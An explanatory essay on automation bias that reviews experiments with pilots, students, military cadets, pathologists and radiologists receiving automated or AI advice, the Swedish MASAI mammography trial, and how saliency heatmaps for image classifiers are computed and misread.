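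In 2026, *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia* compared readings of emergency heart scans with and without colour maps. With colour, readers caught 46% of diseased cases, up from 34%, but correctly cleared 75% of healthy cases, down from 83%. A positive reading therefore became slightly weaker evidence of disease, with its likelihood ratio falling from 2.0 (0.34 ÷ 0.17) to about 1.8 (0.46 ÷ 0.25). Junior residents gained least from the colours, so experience may help people to use a new display as well as making them attached to an old one.

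Sollmann and colleagues report that no formal data exist on how often colours mislead doctors in practice, although displays without a common standard are the norm. One group has begun to set standards for a few MRI measurements. In *Colour map displays* (deSouza, Fuderer and colleagues, 2025), 48 experts completed four rounds of questions and agreed on two uniform maps that colour-blind people can read. They also agreed that every image must include a colour bar.

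One member of the panel rejected the proposed maps throughout, arguing that colour should show which tissue is normal and which is abnormal. *Color‐map recommendation for MR relaxometry maps* treats this as a request for a picture that displays an interpretation instead of the measurement. The red-to-black artery map did this in part, by marking the edge of the normal range with a white border. That probably made the map easier to use, but it also meant that readers depended on whoever had decided where normal begins.

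## A false engine-fire message: experiments on automation bias

People reading a colour map have to find the dangerous regions themselves, whereas an automated warning such as "engine fire" gives them a conclusion. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA, began to study what people do when such a warning contradicts the instruments beside it, and their experiments made automation bias a separate subject of research.

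### The fire that only one display reported

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested pilots of computerised airliners in a flight simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers programmed EICAS, the system that monitors the engines on such aircraft and shows warnings on a screen, to report an engine fire that did not exist. Before the flight, they had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

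Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Afterwards, the same pilots said in a questionnaire that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Since they knew this rule, ignorance doesn't explain the shutdowns.

When the pilots described how they had decided, they also tended to remember expected cues that had never appeared. An investigator who had only their accounts might conclude that several instruments had indicated a fire. The crew of the Vincennes likewise remembered altitudes consistent with an attack, and only the ship's tapes showed otherwise.

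The engine-fire test had no comparison group, so it can't show how many pilots would have shut down the engine if the same warning had come from an ordinary gauge. Aviation Today mentions another simulator study that compared crews using paper checklists with crews using electronic ones that sensed the aircraft's state automatically. In that study, 25% of the paper group and 75% of the electronic group shut down an engine.

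### Students with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a laboratory experiment that gave a more precise comparison. In it, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response.

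The eight flights included 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told the students who had the aid that it could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
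| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 missed (41%) | 0.2 missed (3%) |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.9 instructions followed (65%) | No instructions to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, while 23% followed all of them. The 3% in the table slightly understates how often the other group missed events, because any button press, even the wrong one, counted as noticing. But the same rule applied to both groups, so it can't explain the gap between 3% and 41%.

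The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about eleven more of the 88 ordinary events than students without it, and to about six fewer of the other twelve. Their total was almost exactly the 88 they would have scored by obeying the aid blindly. If they had used it as a reminder and checked every instruction against the gauges, they could in principle have scored 100.

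When asked, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they estimated that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors of both kinds. Doubting the aid may lead people to check it, or people who check it may find more reasons to doubt it.

### A second person, a warning and a sense of responsibility

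Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka tested this arrangement with another 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The second member of each pair helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties.

Having a partner made no significant difference. Across the whole experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If a lone student misses 31% of such events, two students who miss them independently should both miss only about 10%, or roughly 0.6 of the six. The pairs missed far more than that. The second person was busy with the arithmetic, but people also tend to put in less effort when they share a task, and both members of a pair were looking at the same aid, so an event it failed to announce was easier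 for both to miss.

The researchers also varied the training. They told one group that it could check the aid's instructions and another that it must. They told a third group that it must check, and also taught it about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Participants in these groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 wrong instructions respectively. Only the explanation of the errors made a significant difference, and it did not affect how many unannounced events people missed. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction had no measurable effect.

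The European Union's AI Act names automation bias and requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of this bias. Skitka's results suggest that awareness would help people resist some wrong advice, but would be unlikely to help them notice a problem the system didn't flag.

The evidence is mixed on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some of their pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people. In a later experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The results may differ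 because professional pilots already feel responsible for an aircraft, so an experimenter can add little to that feeling.

### Failing to look, and looking without taking it in

A person who follows a wrong instruction from a computer might not have checked the gauges, or might have checked them but trusted the computer more. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities by telling participants what the gauges showed. In a written scenario, 70 students were flying a twin-engined aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges.

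The students usually followed whichever source was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), their average was 0.01. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people in the simulated flights had probably not checked the gauges, because students who saw both sources showed no general preference for the computer.

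Students showed a different preference in the car and reactor scenarios, where one source called for action and the other implied that nothing was wrong. They tended to follow the source that called for action. In the reactor scenario, they followed the computer in about 68% of their choices when it called for a shutdown, and the gauges in about 69% when the gauges called for one and the computer did not. The false fire message also called for action, while the contrary instruments implied doing nothing, so some of what looked like deference to a computer may have been a preference for acting in an emergency.

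A person can also look straight at a gauge and fail to take in what it shows. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey included this possibility in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They linked automation bias to complacency, the habit of monitoring a machine less closely than it needs. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, and it affects experts as well as beginners. If an aid is usually right, people turn their attention to the tasks that have no aid.

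Automation bias can lead to an omission error because nobody looks at the gauge. It can also lead to a commission error even when somebody does look, because people can look at a reading without taking it in. In experiments by Manzey's group with a simulated life-support system, some participants called up every reading they needed to see that the aid's diagnosis was wrong, and then followed the diagnosis anyway.

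Skitka's written scenarios could not have detected people looking at a gauge without taking in what it showed, because the scenarios described each reading in words and the researchers made sure that the students understood. The scenarios are good evidence against the explanation that people simply believe computers know best, but they don't show whether the people in the simulated flights failed to look at the gauges or looked without paying attention.

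The attentional account might also explain the pilots' false memories. A pilot who glanced at the other indicators without registering them would remember having checked, and might later fill in what he expected to have seen. But a pilot who never looked could form the same false memory when later asked to justify a decision, so we can't tell from the memories alone which happened.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That fits Skitka's results if "prevent" means "eliminate". The students who learned about the errors followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those with ordinary training, which would be worthwhile in a real control room.

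### When following the machine is reasonable

All this assumes that following the aid was a mistake in reasoning, not just a decision that turned out badly. Nobody can check everything, and a person who relies on an aid that is nearly always right will sometimes be wrong, even if relying on it is a good policy. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that researchers cannot call an operator complacent for missing something until they have worked out how often an ideal operator would have looked.

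How much a pilot should trust a fire message when the other indicators look normal depends on how often such messages have been right. Suppose that a fire message is right 99 times in 100, so the odds of a real fire are 99 to 1 when it appears. Suppose also that the other indicators all stay normal in 2% of real fires and 95% of false alarms. Normal readings then have a likelihood ratio of 0.02 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.021, and the odds fall to roughly 2.1 to 1. The chance of a fire is still 68%, so a pilot who examined and understood every indicator would be acting sensibly in shutting down the engine.

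If the message is right only nine times in ten, the same normal readings lower the chance of a fire to about 16%. If it is right half the time, the readings lower the chance to 2%. The pilot's action is the same in each case, so an observer who recorded only the action could not tell whether the pilot had judged well.

A check is worth making when the chance that the aid is wrong, multiplied by the harm of following it, outweighs the effort of checking. In Skitka's first experiment, six of the aid's 94 instructions were wrong, so checking them all was worthwhile only if a wrong response was at least 16 times as bad as losing a moment's attention. It may not have been that bad for a student earning course credit. But for an airline pilot deciding whether to shut down an engine, looking at five indicators is a small effort compared with the harm a wrong decision could do.

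The competing explanations do make different predictions, provided that an experiment records more than the final decision:

| Explanation | Does the person look at the contrary reading? | Can the person report it straight afterwards? | What should change the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to check | No | No | Putting the reading where nobody can miss it |
| Looking without taking it in | Yes | Poorly | Fewer competing tasks |
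| Belief that the machine knows better | Yes | Yes | Evidence that the machine is often wrong |
| Reasonable reliance | When a look is worth its cost | Yes, after looking | More frequent or more harmful errors by the aid |

Researchers would need to set fixed reliability levels for the aid and the other instruments, let people learn them, and attach real penalties to checking and to mistakes. They could use an eye tracker to record where people looked, and ask a question immediately after the decision to test what they had noticed. In some trials the same advice should come from a person, and sometimes the advice should be to do nothing. Otherwise, a general willingness to take advice, or a preference for action, could be mistaken for a bias towards machines.

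Skitka's flights met some of these conditions. The gauges were always right and the students knew it, so anyone who read them correctly had no good reason to follow an instruction that contradicted them. But nobody tracked the students' eye movements, and the students faced no penalty for mistakes. The aid also did not seem to free much attention for other work, since students who had it were no better at keeping the symbol on its target. This is slight evidence against the idea that they had made an efficient trade.

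The pilots said afterwards that the fire message alone did not justify shutting down the engine, so by their own standard they had made a mistake. Fire messages had presumably been reliable in their careers, though, which makes the shutdown easier to defend.

### Cadets, civilians and advice about enemy aircraft

Armed forces now use AI to help choose targets, including in the American war against Iran, so it matters whether soldiers follow bad advice more readily than civilians do. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were 25 or younger and had attended university, so they were roughly similar to the cadets.

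Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants were told that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.

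In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Cadets refused correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Both pairs of figures may be misleading, because the 516 cadet trials behind them are about the number expected if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. For rounds with wrong advice only, their statistical model predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets still do better, but both groups look about twice as susceptible as they do in the headline figures.

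The figures for refusing correct advice are harder to interpret, and they are poor evidence that either group was averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer, but the problem may be larger. If the advice was right in about half of the trials, then 44% of all trials would be nearly nine-tenths of those with correct advice. People are unlikely to have rejected good advice that often, so the count probably includes many whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

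The practice rounds suggest another reason for caution. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice from a source described as trained for it. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of ability.

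Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have made the cadets more discerning, but the study can't establish that. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time young people everywhere had more experience of AI. The samples also differed in nationality and sex, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. If training explained the difference, knowledge of AI might be expected to matter, but it did not predict who followed wrong advice.

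Cadets switched their answers in 6.5% of trials after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was significant, so the experiment mostly measured willingness to take advice from anyone. The cadets did respond to the adviser's credentials, switching in 8.5% of trials when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not. It is reasonable to rely more on a well-tested adviser, although these credentials were fictitious and the advice was equally good in both cases.

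A real system would be right far more often than this one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The cadets' low error rate might rise after a year of using a system that was almost always correct.

Kahn and colleagues also use Vincennes as an example of people rejecting a correct machine, mistakenly writing that Aegis identified flight 655 as a civilian airliner. Aegis left the identification to the crew, who misread its data. Misreading data is a different failure from overriding a machine's identification and needs a different remedy.

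### Experts doing their own work

Many experiments on AI advice recruit people online and give them unfamiliar tasks. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) suspect that this is why findings on automation bias conflict. They count nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, although they describe ten that found it.

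Five of the studies that found bias used paid online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with relevant expertise but gave them work outside their usual role, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The remaining three tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts doing suitable tasks.

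Ziadeh and Knoche offer motivation as the explanation. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, and accepting the computer's answer saves time. By Moray and Inagaki's argument, these workers may be relying on the aid reasonably, given what they stand to gain. But the survey compares a few studies that differed in many other ways. Several of those that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something in front of them, and Ziadeh and Knoche accept that difficulty may also increase reliance.

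Mosier's pilots are evidence against the idea that expertise and a familiar task are enough to prevent automation bias. They were professionals in a realistic cockpit, and nearly all of them followed the false message. Unlike many people in studies of AI advice, however, they were also flying an aircraft, and they saw the computer's conclusion before they had formed their own. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation first, and that they use it more appropriately and decide more accurately when they can form a view beforehand. The cadets and the public in the West Point comparison always gave their own answer first, which may have helped to keep both groups' rates of switching low. Pilots need to see an engine-fire warning immediately, but many other kinds of automated advice could be withheld until the user has formed a view.

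## Pathologists and radiologists reading images with AI advice

A pathologist examining a tissue sample usually has time to form an opinion before seeing any advice, unlike a pilot facing an engine-fire warning. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) compared experts' judgments of the same images with and without AI advice. The advice made their estimates more accurate on average, but in 38 cases an expert who had first been right was wrong after seeing incorrect advice.

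### Estimating the share of tumour cells

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist often estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If the percentage is too low, the test can miss a mutation and doctors may choose the wrong treatment. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells.

Counting the cells would take too long, so pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells by eye. This is difficult because the percentage is based on the number of cells, not the area they cover. Tumour cells can be much larger than the immune cells around them, so they may fill half of an image while making up far less than half of its cells.

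The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. Just over half had more than 15 years' experience. They first estimated the percentage in 20 images without help, then judged the same images again after a two-week break with the AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real cell detector trained on breast-cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the others.

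In each round, ten of the images had a ten-second countdown. These images blurred after 7.5 seconds, but people could still answer after the countdown ended.

| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but everyone did the unaided round first, so practice may explain part of it. The countdown seems to have hurt performance less when people had the AI's help, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46).

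### Negative consultations, anchoring and false confirmation

Advice can be involved in a wrong answer in several ways, which these invented cases illustrate:

| | True percentage | First estimate | AI's estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative consultation | 20 | 22 | 40 | 32 |
| Anchoring | 60 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| False confirmation | 15 | 32 | 35 | 33 |

In a negative consultation, the reader abandons a correct first judgment after receiving wrong advice. Here the pathologist correctly put the sample below the 25% threshold, then moved it above. In anchoring, the reader's estimate shifts towards the advice, whether the advice is good or bad. If the true figure in the second row were 40%, the same shift would have improved the estimate. In false confirmation, the advice matches the reader's error, so the reader has no obvious reason to look again.

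Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. The 28 participants made 560 judgments with the AI's help. In 38 of them (about 7%), wrong advice led a participant to change a correct first answer to a wrong one, which is a negative consultation. In another 29, correct advice led a participant to fix a wrong answer. By this measure, following the AI made nine more answers wrong than it corrected, even though it reduced the average error. This is possible because moving an estimate from 24% to 26% crosses the threshold but barely changes the error, while moving one from 70% to 50% may make it much more accurate without crossing the threshold.

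The 7% is low partly because the researchers calculated it from all 560 judgments, though a negative consultation is possible only when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. If that had been true of 140 judgments, a number invented for illustration, people would have given up a correct answer in 27% of them.

The AI may not have caused all 38 errors. People who make estimates from the same image two weeks apart will often give different answers, and some of those answers will cross the threshold by chance. A comparison group that did both rounds without AI would have shown how often this happens.

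Time pressure did not change the rate, which was 19 in 280 both with and without the countdown. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points against 19.4, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. That conclusion is weakly supported, because each condition had only 19 such cases and the errors varied widely.

### How strongly the advice pulled

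A common measure of anchoring is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. In the anchoring example above, the weight is (50 − 60) ÷ (40 − 60), or 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always falls between 0 and 1, and found an average of 0.51. Their version does not account for the direction of the change, so it can count a move away from the advice as reliance on it. For example, someone who goes from 30% to 20% after the AI suggests 50% scores 0.25.

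In a statistical model that treats the final estimate as a mixture of the participant's first estimate and the AI's, the first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it, so participants seem to have relied on the advice more when they were short of time. More experienced participants relied on it less.

These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. The AI and the person taking a second look both assessed the same image, so their estimates would tend to rise and fall together even if the person ignored the AI.

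A weight near one half may also not have been a mistake. The AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate in 297 cases and further from it in 234, and averaging two estimates is sensible when they are about equally good. It is more worrying that people still gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.30 when it was the worse of the two.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used data from the same experiment to study false confirmation. The researchers selected cases in which the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all wrong by more than five points in the same direction. When the AI's estimate was also within 15 points of the person's first estimate, the AI's had a weight of 0.60 and the person's 0.25. In a separate group of errors, where the two estimates were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47.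 The researchers concluded that people trust an AI more when it makes the same mistake they do.

That is plausible, but a model can't easily separate the influence of two estimates that are nearly the same. The two groups of cases also had different entry rules, and the weights don't show how often false confirmation happens. The paper cites an experiment on ear infections in which two-thirds of all errors were wrong diagnoses that the AI had confirmed, and hardly any of the doctors changed their minds. Many of those errors would presumably have occurred without the AI.

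### Radiologists and wrong advice

An earlier experiment with mammograms (breast X-rays) found a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

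| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time in the set of 40. If the percentages in the table apply to that set, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time overall, the middle group 64% and the very experienced group 71%. In that case, most of the radiologists would have done better by copying every suggestion.

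The experiment does not show how many errors the bad advice caused because, as Diagnostic Imaging reports, the researchers did not test the radiologists without the AI. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures don't directly apply to a real product. The ten correct suggestions at the start had also given the radiologists some reason to trust the AI.

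In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans, with and without AI. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, they did so in only 7 of 30. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. The samples were small, but experience also reduced reliance on AI advice in the mammography and pathology experiments.

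Another mammography study recorded where radiologists looked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers they caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. They looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The early experiments on automation bias lacked this kind of evidence. It suggests that at least some omission errors happen because people don't look.

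### Good advice that radiologists underuse

People can also lose accuracy by giving too little weight to an AI's advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimates beside the image. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' answers towards them but did not make those answers more accurate on average.

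The researchers compared the radiologists with Bayes' rule. In logarithms, its multiplication of odds by likelihood ratio becomes an addition, and each part can have a weight:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

Bayes' rule gives the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own assessment a weight of 1 each. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists give the AI's evidence a weight (b) of 0.26 and their own assessment a weight (d) of 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI supplies independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The chance should rise to 71%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to 35%.

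The radiologists became less accurate when the AI was uncertain, which cancelled out the gains they made when it was confident that a disease was absent. Underweighting the AI would waste some of its value but should not cause this drop, because each judgment would still move in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the drop to a second mistake, which was treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence although it came from the same X-ray the radiologists had just examined.

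Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, a radiologist sees a shadow and thinks the chance is 60%, and the AI's estimate is 30%. On its own, 30% is evidence of disease because it is well above 10%, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will become more confident that the patient has the disease. But if the AI usually gives 60% to X-rays with such a shadow, 30% is a low score, and the radiologist should become less confident.

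This experiment measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test. The AI was an academic model published in 2019, and radiologists who gave too little weight to a better model would lose more accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. This conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes, which training might reduce. It is also based on the average radiologist, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI.

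People can give advice too little weight in general and still accept it when it is wrong, so the radiologists in the mammography experiment did not necessarily have the opposite fault. The form of the advice may also matter, since readers can see uncertainty in a probability of 50% but not in a BI-RADS rating alone.

### What happened in Swedish screening

The MASAI trial, run within routine breast-cancer screening in Sweden, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious findings. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

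*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises.

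| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, these rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI.

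AI-supported screening was more sensitive and found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, but it prevented only about two interval cancers. Since women were assigned to the groups at random, most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some that would never have done harm. The European panel favours the first interpretation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

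### Better totals, with new errors inside them

MASAI's results do not conflict with the laboratory findings, because AI can cause some errors while preventing more. Suppose that 80 women in a group of 10,000 have a cancer that screening could find. With sensitivities close to those in the trial, standard reading would find 59 of them and AI-supported reading 64. The numbers inside this table are invented:

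| | Found with AI | Missed with AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found without AI | 55 | 4 | 59 |
| Missed without AI | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Total | 64 | 16 | 80 |

Suppose the AI draws attention to nine cancers that radiologists would have missed, but also leads them to pass over four that they would have caught, perhaps because it left those places unmarked. The net gain is five. The trial could measure only the totals, because each woman's mammogram was read using only one of the two methods. A gain of 20 cancers and a loss of 15 would produce the same totals.

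Equal false alarm rates could hide the same kind of exchange. At a specificity of 98.5%, either method would unnecessarily recall about 149 of the 9,920 healthy women, but not necessarily the same women.

Some of the losses might come from having fewer readers rather than from automation bias. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version of the AI used in MASAI on past mammograms. The AI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rule, the rest would have had one reader instead of two, so a cancer could go undetected because there was no second reader to catch it.

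The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't separate the benefit of radiologists following the marks from the benefit of sending the riskiest mammograms to two readers. In the pathology experiment, the same people judged each image twice, so Rosbach and colleagues could count how many answers got better and how many got worse. But their experiment provides little evidence about what AI would do for patients.

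### Judging before seeing the advice

One possible remedy is to have readers record a judgment before they see the AI's advice. The pathology experiment did not test this, because its unaided round took place two weeks before the aided round, in which the advice was on the screen from the start.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it helps to have veterinary radiologists enter a provisional answer before seeing an AI's advice on an X-ray. Those who did so agreed with the AI less often, whether its advice was right or wrong, and rated the advice as less useful. The procedure therefore protects people from bad advice partly by making them more resistant to all advice. That may be worthwhile if they tend to follow the AI too readily, but it would make matters worse for radiologists like those in the chest X-ray experiment, who already gave the AI's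 advice too little weight.

Surprisingly, the provisional answers did not make the task take longer. However, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports several chest CT studies in which radiologists took longer when they saw the AI's results only after reading the scan. Seeing the results from the start was faster and made their performance only slightly worse, a loss that a busy hospital might reasonably accept.

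Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice also doesn't teach people how to combine the two. In one part of the chest X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Agarwal and colleagues used those paired answers to estimate how much weight the radiologists gave to the AI and to their own judgment. The radiologists still underused the AI and counted the same evidence twice.

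Making a first judgment before seeing the AI's advice would also not prevent false confirmation, because the reader has already made the mistake that the AI then repeats. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw an AI's output and then reconsidered. When they changed their rating, they sometimes said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

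## Heatmaps offered as explanations of image classifiers

Doctors might judge an AI's advice better if they could see what it was based on. For models that classify images, developers often supply a saliency map, a heatmap meant to show which parts of an image influenced the model's output. The doctor must then interpret the map too, and people can misread it even when the software has computed it correctly.

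### From pixels to a heatmap

An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel and computes a score for each possible label, or class, such as "pneumonia". The simplest kind of saliency map, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues describe in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), shows how sensitive a class score is to each pixel:

saliency of a pixel = |∂S ÷ ∂x|

S is the class score and x is the pixel's brightness. The fraction is the gradient, which is how fast the score changes when the brightness changes very slightly. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the change counts, not its direction.

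Suppose brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the pneumonia score by 0.03, and brightening another by the same amount lowers it by 0.001. The gradients are 3 and −0.1, so the first pixel appears 30 times as strongly on the map. The map doesn't show that brightening the second pixel lowers the score.

A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it can make an important region look irrelevant. For example, a model's score might rise with the amount of white haze in a lung but level off once the haze covers a tenth of it. If haze covers half of a patient's lung, changing one pixel doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero even though the haze is the whole reason the score is high. A method called integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging each pixel's gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the real one, then multiplying the average by the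 pixel's brightness.

Pixel-by-pixel maps also tend to look speckled. Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, highlights broader regions:

1. The network processes the image. Its last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, which are coarse grids recording how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position.
2. The software calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
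3. It averages the gradients within each feature map. The average becomes that feature map's weight.
4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results, cell by cell.
5. It sets any negative totals to zero, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and displays it in colour.

If two feature maps have weights of 2 and −1, a cell with values 3 and 1 gets a total of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and looks hot. A cell with values 1 and 4 gets 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which becomes zero. The second cell held evidence against the disease, but on the heatmap it looks the same as a cell that had no effect.

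### The right place for the wrong reason

If the method works as intended, a bright region is evidence that the score depended on that part of the image. Readers often go further and infer that the model detected the disease there, or that its answer had a sound medical basis.

Chest X-rays of a collapsed lung show why it is risky to trust a heatmap because it highlights the expected area. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on the image. As *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains, a classifier can therefore learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. The drain is usually on the same side as the collapsed lung, so the heatmap could be bright where a radiologist would expect it to be. The model could still fail on patients who have no drain yet, who most need a diagnosis.

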